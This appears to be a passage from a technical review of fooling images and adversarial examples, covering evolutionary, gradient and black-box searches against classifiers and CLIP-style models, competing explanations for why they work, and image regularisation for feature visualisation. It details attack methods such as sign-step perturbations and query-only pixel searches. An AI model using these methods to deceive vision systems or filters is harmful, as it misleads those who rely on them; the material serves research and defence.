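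The algorithm mutates a list of numbers called a genome, and an encoding determines how the genome describes an image. In a direct encoding, each number is one pixel value, so an MNIST image has 784 genes, and a 256 by 256 ImageNet image with three values per pixel has 196,608. The values started as uniform random noise within the valid range. Each gene initially had a 10% chance of mutating, and this chance halved every 1,000 generations.

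On MNIST, the search took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that the network classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99%. The images looked like static. Nguyen and colleagues thought MNIST's small training set might be the cause, and that a network trained on the much larger ImageNet might be harder to fool.

The ImageNet results at first seemed to support this. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was only 21.59%, although the images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99% or more. But the search was short for the size of the problem. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and got a median of 25.89% with the original settings, which amount to about 8,000 classifier queries per class. With 50,000 queries per class, the median rose to 99.91%. AlexNet therefore took longer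 to fool than the MNIST network, but was hardly more resistant once the search was long enough.

### Evolution with a pattern-producing network

The second encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The CPPN runs once for every pixel to draw an image. Evolution changes the CPPN's connections, weights and functions rather than individual pixels, so one mutation can change the whole picture.

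CPPNs tend to produce regular shapes. A Gaussian function of the horizontal coordinate gives the same value at equal distances to the left and right of the centre, which makes the image symmetrical. A sine function of the vertical coordinate repeats a pattern down the image. Each CPPN starts without hidden units and gains them over time, so simple patterns come first. This does restrict the image, since a small CPPN can't produce static, but it doesn't favour images that look like photographs, and the search doesn't penalise unnatural ones.

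CPPNs can draw recognisable things. On the website Picbreeder, people had evolved CPPN images by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. AlexNet's top label for these images was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. Nguyen and colleagues thought that evolution might produce such pictures again if AlexNet's confidence scores replaced human selection, but it mostly produced unrecognisable patterns. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in the evolved images was 88.11%, and many images reached 99.99%. That median was slightly higher than the 86.7% for ImageNet validation photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, and well above the 60.3% for all the validation photographs.

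The patterns often contain some feature of the class. The image for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. On MNIST, images for the digit 1 tend to have vertical bars. Many of the ImageNet patterns repeat one element. When the researchers removed some of the copies by hand, the confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition wasn't only a by-product of the encoding.

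Separate runs produced different patterns for the same class, which suggests that there are many ways to reach a high score. Dogs and cats were the hardest targets. One explanation is that ImageNet includes many breeds, so an image that raises the score for one spaniel probably raises the scores for other spaniels too, as the third pixel did for the second class in the example above. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the network overfitted less to dogs and cats because it was trained on so many images of them. Their results don't show which explanation is right.

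### Whether the images fool other networks

To see whether fooling images transfer as adversarial examples do, Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They evolved 1,000 CPPN images against each network and tested them on the other. On average, both networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the images. The figure for two MNIST networks was 46.0%.

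Transfer was weaker between different architectures. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of the images evolved against AlexNet. Both figures are far above the 0.1% expected from random guesses among 1,000 classes.

Two networks are more likely to give an image the same label than the same confidence. The two ImageNet networks of the same design agreed on the label with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the images. When the labels matched, the network used in the search was more confident 96.6% of the time. The CPPN images therefore seem to combine features that many networks respond to with details tuned to one of them.

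A search for an image that fools several networks can include them all. Nguyen and colleagues scored each image by its average confidence across AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with an average confidence of at least 90%, and the median was 65.2%.

### Whether the search was necessary

In the same month, Goodfellow and colleagues replied that the evolutionary search was overkill, except perhaps on ImageNet. They gave MNIST classifiers 10,000 unoptimised samples of Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each pixel. They counted a sample as an error if the classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%.

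A maxout network with a softmax output made this error on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Replacing softmax with a separate sigmoid for each digit reduced the error rate to 68%. A shallow softmax classifier had an error rate of 59.8%, so the error did not require a deep network. A radial basis function network, which gives high scores only to inputs close to certain stored points, made no errors. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network failed on 93.4% of 1,000 samples.

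However, pure noise doesn't let one choose the class. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its MNIST errors as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, nearly half the errors were frogs, and none were aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. To target a class i, Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step to a noise sample x:

x′ = x + ε ∂P_i/∂x.

(A caption in the paper describes a step along the sign of the gradient instead.) If the target class doesn't reach 50%, you draw a new sample and try again. On CIFAR-10, a single try succeeded 75.3% of the time on average. It always worked for frogs and trucks, even though unmodified noise had never been classified as a truck. Aeroplanes were the hardest, at 24.7%, so they need about four tries on average.

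The paper gives MNIST pixels as values from 0 to 1, but a Gaussian variable with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 falls in that range only 34% of the time. A typical sample would therefore have about 516 of its 784 pixels outside the range, so the 98.35% error rate applies to inputs that no ordinary image file could contain. Large values also make the test easier to fail, because a linear model's predictions become more extreme the further an input lies from the training data, as Goodfellow and colleagues note.

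The CIFAR-10 results are harder to check. Goodfellow and colleagues preprocessed the photographs to have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the noise was roughly twice as spread out as the photographs. They don't say whether reversing the preprocessing would give valid pixels for the samples. The one-step method starts from the same kind of noise, so the same doubt applies to its 75.3% success rate.

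Classifiers can be confidently wrong even on images within the valid range, since Nguyen and colleagues evolved their MNIST images within it and still reached 99.99% confidence. The two groups also set different standards. Goodfellow and colleagues counted a probability just above 50% as a success, while Nguyen and colleagues sought near-certainty and, on ImageNet, had 1,000 classes to deal with. Goodfellow and colleagues expected their method to work less well with more classes, because a step towards one class may also raise the probability of another.

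They were right that nobody with access to the weights needs evolutionary search, as Nguyen and colleagues' own gradient ascent also shows. They also argued that the geometric patterns came from how the search encoded images. The evidence supports this, since direct encoding produced static on the same AlexNet for which CPPNs produced regular shapes.

### Vision transformers

The ImageNet networks in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments were all convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and lets information pass between all of them from the first layer. In *SPOOF*, Gupta and colleagues compared AlexNet with ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 16-by-16-pixel patches.

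Besides repeating both kinds of evolution, they tested a much simpler search, also called SPOOF. It starts from a black image, picks one colour value of one pixel at random and gives it a random new value within the valid range of 0 to 1. It keeps the change if confidence in the target class rises and undoes it otherwise. The search works on one image per class and uses no gradients. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

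| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, direct encoding | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Evolution, direct encoding | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| Evolution, CPPN | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Evolution, CPPN | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The transformer was by far the easiest to fool with static. After 8,000 queries per class, its median confidence was 95.08%, while both convolutional networks were below 30%. The SPOOF images are black squares with scattered coloured dots, and on ViT-B/16 the search had changed a median of only 3.62% of the image. With CPPN patterns, AlexNet was the easiest to fool. A network's resistance to one kind of meaningless image therefore isn't a good guide to its resistance to another. ResNet-50, for example, looks fairly robust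 in the evolution rows, but SPOOF raised its confidence to 98.02%.

Median confidence can be high even when many images fail. SPOOF's mean confidence was 99.41% on ViT-B/16 but only 79.53% on ResNet-50 and 75.42% on AlexNet, so it did not reach high confidence for some classes on the two convolutional networks. The paper also reports the share of classes fooled, but its standard for success seems lenient. The shorter direct-encoding run on AlexNet has a success rate of 65.4%, even though half of its images had a confidence of 25.89% or less.

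Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 arguably the current state of the art, which overstates the standing of a design from 2020. The comparison includes only one transformer, which may differ from the other two networks in its training as well as its architecture. It shows that a transformer can be very easy to fool, but not that transformers in general are easier to fool than other networks.

### Image-text models

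CLIP and similar models classify a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a ladybug" and picking the best match, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. One network turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and another does the same for each caption. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Even a caption that fits well usually scores only about 0.3.

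These scores are not probabilities, so they don't have to add up to 1. One image can therefore have a high cosine similarity to many captions, whereas its softmax confidence can exceed 50% for only one class in a list. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) used this in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*. They started from a random image, chose 25 ImageNet classes and took 1,000 gradient steps, each time raising whichever of the 25 similarities was lowest. The resulting image was unrecognisable, but it scored higher than 99.92% of the validation photographs of those classes did with their own labels. It also outscored an average of 87.3% of the photographs in the 975 classes they had not targeted, many of which are closely related to the chosen ones.

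In a similar test with the titles of ten famous paintings, the real paintings had similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. One synthesised image scored 0.54 or 0.55 with each of the ten titles.

More recent work finds the same problem with a single target. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) show that optimising pixels directly against CLIP produces an image that matches the target embedding almost perfectly but looks like meaningless noise. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) warns that unconstrained pixel optimisation may exploit the quirks of one model rather than recover real visual content.

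Access to the weights isn't necessary here either. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) adapted the dot-by-dot search to OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP. They started from a white canvas and allowed 50,000 queries per target. For 94.1% of the 1,000 ImageNet captions, the finished image matched its target better than any of the other 999. The search changed only about 440 of the 150,528 colour values (0.29%). The images' average similarity to their target captions was 0.331, compared with 0.267 for real photographs of the class and 0.176 for the blank canvas. The same number of random dots succeeded 0.1% of the time, as expected by chance.

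The effect doesn't require captions. DINOv3 learns from images alone, so Gupta and colleagues represented each class by the average embedding of its 50 validation photographs. The right class was the closest match for 85.8% of the near-blank images.

The success of this search depended heavily on the starting image. On OpenCLIP, the success rate was 35.3% from a black canvas and 0.1% from dense random noise. From noise, the dot-by-dot search found only about 45 changes worth keeping, so it probably got stuck. Freiberger and colleagues also started from a random image but succeeded by using gradients, so the low rate doesn't show that noisy images are safe.

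Transfer was much weaker than in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. Only 1.1% of the images made for one OpenCLIP network had the right caption as their best match on another OpenCLIP network with larger patches, and 0.6% matched the right class on DINOv3. The corresponding rates for CPPN patterns on AlexNet and GoogLeNet were 17% to 21%. This isn't a clean comparison because both the networks and the images differ, but scattered dots seem to depend heavily on exact pixel values. In a test on 64 of the OpenCLIP images, saving them as JPEGs at quality 75 reduced the success rate from 93.8% to 14.1%, and cropping them to 90% of their width and height reduced it to 4.7%.

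## Why images that look like nothing score so high

Any explanation of these images must account for several findings. An optimised change too small to notice can alter a label, while random noise of the same size almost never does. Images made to fool one network often fool others. Classifiers assign labels with near certainty to pictures that show nothing, and many of those pictures consist of fine, grainy detail. Researchers first attributed these findings to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too much like linear functions. Later researchers have refined this argument, disputed it or tried to replace it.

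### How small changes add up

Take a linear classifier whose logit is w·x + b. Adding a change η to the image x raises the logit by w·η. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the most effective η is the sign step, ε times the sign of each weight. Each pixel value then adds ε|w_i| to the logit. For n pixel values with a mean absolute weight of m, the total is

w·η = ε Σ_i |w_i| = εmn.

In the four-pixel example, ε was 0.1, m is 1.75 and n is 4, which gives the same rise of 0.7 as before.

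An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each, has n = 150,528. If m is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the value that changed GoogLeNet's classification, the logit rises by about 10.5. With a sigmoid output, that would raise a class's probability from 1% to 99.7%, even though no colour value changes by more than about the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

If the changes have random signs instead, and all the weights have the same size, each pixel value raises or lowers the logit by 0.00007, and these contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of εm√n, which is about 0.027. The optimised changes move the logit by √n, or 388, times that amount. Random noise would have to be 37 standard deviations above its average to raise the logit by even 1, so in practice it never does.

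Goodfellow and colleagues call this a sort of "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding one message inside another. The sign pattern can dominate the logit because it lines up with the weights, even though the rest of the photograph has a much greater amplitude.

They also point out that ε doesn't depend on n, while the shift can grow in proportion to n. This suggests that larger images are easier to attack, but only if m stays the same. Suppose we double an image's width and height by copying each pixel into a block of four, and divide all the weights by four. Each photograph's logit stays the same. Because n quadruples and m falls to a quarter, the sign step has the same effect, but random noise has half the effect. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) reports that Tanay and Griffin found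 no increase in the adversarial effect with the number of dimensions. Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear classifier that didn't suffer from adversarial examples.

A linear classifier can withstand small changes to its input. One that separates black images from white ones by average brightness, for example, gives each of the n pixels a weight of 1/n. If m is the average weight magnitude, mn is 1, so a sign step of size ε shifts the average by only ε. Black and white are 1 apart, so a shift of 0.007 doesn't change the classification. A linear classifier is vulnerable only if εmn is large compared with the typical difference in logit between the classes, which happens when it relies on many faint patterns rather than one big difference. Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces weights that respond to faint patterns.

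### Rare pockets or broad regions

According to Barati and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples occupy pockets in the space of images that ordinary data almost never reaches. Rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number, yet the chance of picking one at random is zero. Adversarial examples could likewise lie near every photograph without random noise ever producing one.

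The linear account explains the failure of random noise just as well. In the linear classifier above, the wrongly classified images occupy the whole region on one side of a flat boundary. Noise misses them because almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to that boundary. The pocket account also makes transfer between networks hard to explain, since two separately trained networks would need to have pockets in the same places.

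Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples occur only in isolated pockets by moving one MNIST digit, a 4, along its sign direction and plotting all ten logits against the step size ε. The plots were made of long, straight pieces. Once ε was large enough, the classification stayed wrong over a wide range of values. The logits also became very extreme as the image became unrecognisable. They tested only one digit on one maxout network, but Barati and colleagues cite other work showing that adversarial examples form dense regions.

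The pocket account also doesn't explain why training would leave such mistakes behind. Barati and colleagues suggest that, as training data grow, the chance of a mistake may shrink much faster than the size of the worst mistake. They illustrate this with polynomials of degree 30 that classify the numbers between 0 and 1. When trained on evenly spaced points, the polynomials still swung to the wrong answer in places, even with fairly large training sets. Spacing the training points differently removed the swings. Barati and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't explain transfer between different network designs, which the linear account explains more easily.

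### Whether deep networks are linear enough

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that engineers design deep networks to be nearly linear because this makes them easier to train. The most common nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Even in older networks built from curved sigmoid functions, engineers keep the units mostly in the middle range, where the curve is almost straight. The single sign step relies on a linear approximation, so its success on deep networks is the main evidence that they are linear enough.

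A ReLU network divides image space into many regions. Within each region, its output is exactly a linear function of the image plus a constant, and the slope changes at the borders between regions. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an algorithm that finds every such border on a straight line between two images. They applied it to lines between photographs and adversarial versions of them, which a sign step had altered enough to change the network's label. If a photograph and its adversarial version lay in the same region, there would be no borders between them.

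They found many regions along each line, and compared the line with one of the same length in a random direction. For normally trained networks on one of their two datasets, the line in the sign direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as the random one. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so for about a quarter of the images the random line crossed at least as many.

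Crossing many borders wouldn't matter if the gradient were much the same in every region. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the photograph with the gradients along the rest of the line, and found an average difference of more than 250%. They conclude that their results falsify the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation.

They rule out the literal version, in which one linear function covers both images, but a sign step can work under much weaker conditions. If the gradient tripled in size along the way but kept its direction, the difference would be 200%, and the step would work better than the linear formula predicts. The formula εmn is therefore a poor guide to the exact shift in a deep network, but many small contributions can still add up roughly as it describes.

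Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions for the same change in the image. Robust networks are therefore more linear near photographs, which seems to conflict with the claim that ordinary networks are "too linear". Both can be true if robust networks are also flatter, because the damage from a sign step depends on the function's steepness, not its straightness.

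### Why different networks make the same mistake

Changes made against one network should transfer to others if their direction matters more than the exact point they reach. Such a change also raises another network's loss if it is large enough and points at least partly along that network's gradient. This fits the earlier result that amplifying the changes to MNIST digits greatly increased their transfer to separately trained networks. If direction matters more, a change made for one photograph will also often work on others, as Goodfellow and colleagues note.

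Different networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. To test this, they made adversarial examples against a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear.

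On the images that the maxout network got wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same label 54.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. These figures are low partly because the softmax classifier and the RBF network sometimes gave the right label. If those correct answers are excluded, agreement with the maxout network rises to 84.6% for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network.

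Guessing among the nine wrong digits would produce 11% agreement, but a fair baseline would be higher because some digits look alike and any two classifiers might confuse a 4 with a 9. The RBF network's 54.3% may largely reflect such similarities, although Goodfellow and colleagues take its agreement with the softmax classifier (53.6%) as a sign that it too behaves partly like a linear model. The extra 30 points for the softmax classifier are better evidence of shared linear behaviour. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

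### Confidence far from the training data

Fooling images don't have to stay near any photograph, so the logits can change much more. In a linear classifier with no constant terms, multiplying every pixel value by five multiplies every logit by five. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 10, 5 and 0, and the confidence rises from 66.5% to 99.3%. The picture shows the same pattern with more contrast.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for deep networks that are piecewise linear. These include networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU functions and average or max pooling. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region the logit of class k is v_k·x + a_k. If no region has two classes with identical weights v_k, then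 for almost any image x, multiplying x by a large enough number α brings the confidence in some class as close to 100% as one likes.

The proof follows the image outwards as α grows. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't return to it. The line must therefore enter a last region and stay there. In that region, the logit of class k is

S_k(αx) = α(v_k·x) + a_k.

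As α grows, the constants a_k soon stop mattering, and the class with the largest v_k·x leads each of the others by an amount proportional to α. Softmax turns this growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100%. The exception is a direction in which two classes tie exactly for the largest v_k·x.

Real pixels have a maximum value, so nobody can multiply an image by an arbitrarily large α, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images with values between 0 and 1. They measured how large α had to be for random noise to reach 99.9% confidence, then set every value above 1 to 1 and counted how many images still had a confidence above 95%. In a separate test, they gave the same networks blurred noise within the valid range, then used PGD to change each pixel value by up to 0.3 to maximise confidence. The table shows results for four normally trained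 networks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small colour photographs.

| Training set | Median α for 99.9% | Above 95% after clipping | Mean confidence, blurred noise | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

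At the CIFAR-10 median of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values in uniform noise to the maximum, so the picture is mostly white with coloured specks. It is a valid image, and the network is nearly always very confident about it. The theorem doesn't predict that confidence, because clipping moves the image off the line in the proof.

The MNIST network's average confidence on the blurred noise was only 46.3%, so being unlike the training data doesn't guarantee near-certainty. A limited, optimised change then raised the confidence to 100%, so within the range of real images the direction of a change seems to matter more than the distance from the data.

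The black squares with scattered dots in Gupta and colleagues' experiments also support this. Most of their pixel values are zero, the opposite of an image scaled outwards, yet a vision transformer classified them with almost complete confidence. The theorem doesn't cover that network, because its attention layers aren't piecewise linear.

### Features that only separate the classes

As Nguyen and colleagues pointed out, a classifier learns p(y|x) but not p(x). Bayes' rule shows how this leads to high confidence in strange images:

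p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ_j p(x|j) p(j).

Suppose a classifier labels every image as either a jaguar or a leopard, and the two are equally common. Some pattern of static has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ among jaguar photographs and 10⁻⁵⁰³ among leopard photographs. It would practically never appear in either group, but it is a thousand times more likely among the jaguars, so the correct confidence in "jaguar" is 99.9%. Even a perfect classifier would therefore be nearly certain about some meaningless images, because its probabilities are calculated as if every image showed one of its known classes.

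The same reasoning suggests that a classifier only needs to learn the features that distinguish one class from another. Yosinski and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises jaguars by the spots on their fur and ignores their four legs, which many other animals also have. An image of spots alone could then score highly. This would explain why some evolved images contain one telling detail, such as the red stitching of a baseball, without the rest of the object.

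However, Yosinski and colleagues doubt that networks ignore everything else. When they regularised their images with simple operations such as blurring, they got beetles with connected structure across more than 100 of the 227 pixels. Nothing in those operations describes the shape of a beetle, so the large-scale structure must have come from the classifier. They conclude that a network's weights encode the jaguar's spots and, to some extent, its four legs. The weights may therefore contain a good deal of information about whole objects that an unregularised search doesn't need to use.

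The lack of p(x) doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because a generative model, which learns how likely images are, can also be fooled. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one that could classify MNIST digits without a separate classifier. Its error rate was 0.88% on ordinary digits but 97.5% after sign steps with an ε of 0.25. They acknowledge that other kinds of generative training might do better.

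### Why the images are so grainy

None of the accounts so far explains why gradient ascent tends to produce fine, high-frequency patterns. Yosinski and colleagues offer a hypothesis based on the first layer of a convolutional network, where many filters respond to edges and stripes of different widths. Photographs contain much more energy in broad patterns than in fine ones. Across four networks and the ImageNet validation photographs, the five filters for the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest averaged 5.4.

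Suppose both kinds of filter must contribute about equally to a unit in the next layer. For each to contribute 9, the weights must be 0.1 for the broad filter (90 × 0.1) and 1.67 for the fine one (5.4 × 1.67). Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights on its way back to the image. Increasing the fine filter's activation therefore raises the unit's input about 17 times as much as the same increase in the broad filter's, so gradient ascent adds mostly fine patterns.

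Yosinski and colleagues call this explanation tentative. They measured the activations but not the weights the argument depends on, and they assume that a filter's average activation fairly summarises its behaviour. They suggest that something similar may happen in later layers, where features rare in photographs would become too common in optimised images.

*Feature Visualization* attributes an important part of the effect to how networks shrink an image from layer to layer. A strided convolution moves its filter by more than one pixel at a time. With a filter three pixels wide and a stride of two, every second pixel in a row falls under two positions of the filter, and the pixels between fall under only one. In two dimensions, a pixel can receive gradient from one, two or four positions, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, so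 the gradient reaches only that value. The article says, however, that the high-frequency patterns are not fully understood.

Both explanations concern the gradient, so neither applies to the static that Nguyen and colleagues evolved without using gradients. The grain in those images came from the direct encoding. The smoother CPPN images scored about as well or better on AlexNet, so a meaningless image doesn't need grain to score high.

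### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to change

The linear account left open why training produces weights that respond to faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed an answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019): these patterns really do help to predict the label. In Barati and colleagues' summary, a feature is a number f(x) computed from the image, and the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label across ordinary images. It is non-robust if adversarial changes Δ(x) weaken that correlation:

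E[y f(x)] > E[y f(x + Δ(x))],

where E stands for the average over images. A faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs would be an example. Using it improves the classifier's accuracy, so training gives it weight, even though a tiny change to the pixels can add the texture or remove it.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by relabelling adversarial examples and training on them. For example, one could alter a photograph of a dog until a classifier labels it "cat", then use "cat" as its training label. To a person, the labels in the new training set look wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports that a network trained this way still behaves correctly on unaltered images. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats, since training on meaningless quirks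 of the first classifier should teach a network nothing useful about real cats.

Barati and colleagues also describe the reverse test, in which Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the training images. The resulting classifiers were less vulnerable but also less accurate, as one would expect if those features carry real information.

This account explains transfer well, since networks trained on similar photographs can learn the same faint patterns. It also explains why people see nothing in a high-scoring image, since the useful patterns may be invisible to them. It is compatible with the linear account, which describes how the patterns add up once a network has learned them. It explains less about noise scaled far outside the valid range, where any small difference between the logits grows with distance whether or not it reflects a useful pattern.

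### More features than dimensions

Researchers have recently looked for the cause in how a network stores what it has learned. They often describe each feature in a layer as a direction in the space of that layer's activations. A layer with d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold more features if some directions overlap, which is called superposition. The output layer of ResNet-18, for example, has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes using only 512 dimensions, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

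Overlap makes features interfere. If feature i has direction v_i, of length 1, and activation a_i, the network's reading for feature j is

a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j·v_i).

Suppose a hundred other features each overlap with feature j by 0.05. An ordinary photograph activates only a few features. If five of the hundred are fully active, they add 0.25 to the reading, which the network can cancel with a small negative constant. An attacker can instead activate all hundred by 0.2 each, which adds 1, as much as if feature j were fully present. Small effects accumulate here as they do in the linear account, but they come from unrelated features rather than from individual pixels.

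Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurred. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable to small changes, except for a dip when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. Ordinary networks had about twice as much average interference between features as those trained on adversarial examples.

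Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real classifier, so for ResNet-18 Gorton and Lewis used the error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy. These autoencoders are trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, and their errors were smaller on more robust versions of the network. The researchers interpret this as less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error. But a more robust network might carry less detail about the image, which would also make its activations easier to rebuild.

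They also counted the active autoencoder features in the last stage of ResNet-18. The average was 126 for ordinary images and 351 after PGD, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But the average was only 128 after a single sign step, which can also change the label, so an attack may work without a large rise in active features.

Stevinson and colleagues worked out which changes interference should favour. In their artificial task, each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to squeeze this evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. To move the answer from class j to class k most efficiently, one should change the evidence for each class i in proportion to

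v_i·(v_k − v_j).

If the class directions were at right angles, the best attack would change the evidence only for classes j and k. When the directions overlap, it also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, so it looks arbitrary. The changes that PGD found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted changes, compared with about 0 for random changes. Attack transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their feature directions became more alike.

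The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the main version of the artificial network is linear throughout and the predicted change is just the gradient of the difference between two logits. PGD follows a gradient, so it should find nearly the same change in any linear classifier, with or without superposition. The transfer result is more informative because it connects shared mistakes to shared geometry. Stevinson and colleagues also report the predicted pattern in attacks on vision transformers that had a narrow layer added just before the output and were trained on small photographs.

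Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient, not necessary. An older experiment supports this weaker claim. Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier for 3s and 7s had one set of weights and no hidden layer, so it had no features to superpose, but sign steps still raised its error rate to 99%.

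## Regularising the image by hand so that people recognise it

Whatever makes networks respond so strongly to fine and scattered detail, the person running the search can keep that detail out of the image without touching the network. One way is to follow every gradient step with an operation r that makes the image slightly more like a photograph:

x ← r( x + η ∂a/∂x ).

Here, a is the activation to raise and η is the step size. Yosinski and colleagues tried four operations, each aimed at a different fault in unregularised images, and other researchers have added more. All are based on simple ideas about how photographs look, and none requires training a second network.

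### Shrinking, blurring and clipping

L2 decay multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below one:

r(x) = (1 − θ) x.

Since an image of zeros stands for the average training photograph, decay pulls the image towards that average. It takes most from the largest values, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. If the gradient g at a pixel stayed constant, the pixel would stop growing once decay removed as much as each step added, at

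x = ηg (1 − θ) / θ.

That is 99 steps' worth of growth when θ = 0.01, but only 2.3 when θ = 0.3. Yosinski and colleagues found that the optimisation fails if decay is too strong, presumably because the image never gets far enough from the average photograph for the unit to respond.

Decay shrinks fine and broad patterns in the same proportion, so it does little to remove grain. Gaussian blur reduces grain by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduces a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels to about 1% of its strength, but keeps 98% of a wave 32 pixels long. The gradient keeps adding fine detail back, so the final image is a balance between the gradient and the blur. Blurring takes more computation than the other operations, so Yosinski and colleagues did it only every few steps. This loses little because one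 wider blur can replace several narrow ones. Too much blur removes real edges along with the noise, as *Feature Visualization* notes. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, keeps edges somewhat better.

Decay and blur leave an image fairly smooth and moderate in contrast, but nearly every pixel still has some gradient, so the background tends to fill with faint patterns that each add a little to the activation. To get the main object on a plain background, Yosinski and colleagues clipped pixels of small norm, setting to zero those whose norm across the red, green and blue values fell below a chosen percentile.

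They also tried clipping the pixels that contributed least to the activation, because a faint pixel can still affect it strongly. Measuring each contribution directly would mean setting each of the 51,529 pixels to zero in turn and rerunning the network each time. They instead approximated it by multiplying each colour value by its gradient, adding the three products and taking the absolute value of the sum. For example, a grey-scale pixel with a value of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.01 has a contribution of 0.005, while one with a value of 0.1 and a gradient of 2 has a contribution of 0.2. Clipping by norm would remove the second pixel first, although its estimated contribution is forty times as large. Clipping too many pixels by either measure makes the image harder to interpret.

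### Total variation and random movements

Total variation is a penalty with much the same effect as blurring. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced it to this field when they reconstructed photographs from a network's activations. A simple version adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ |x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}|.

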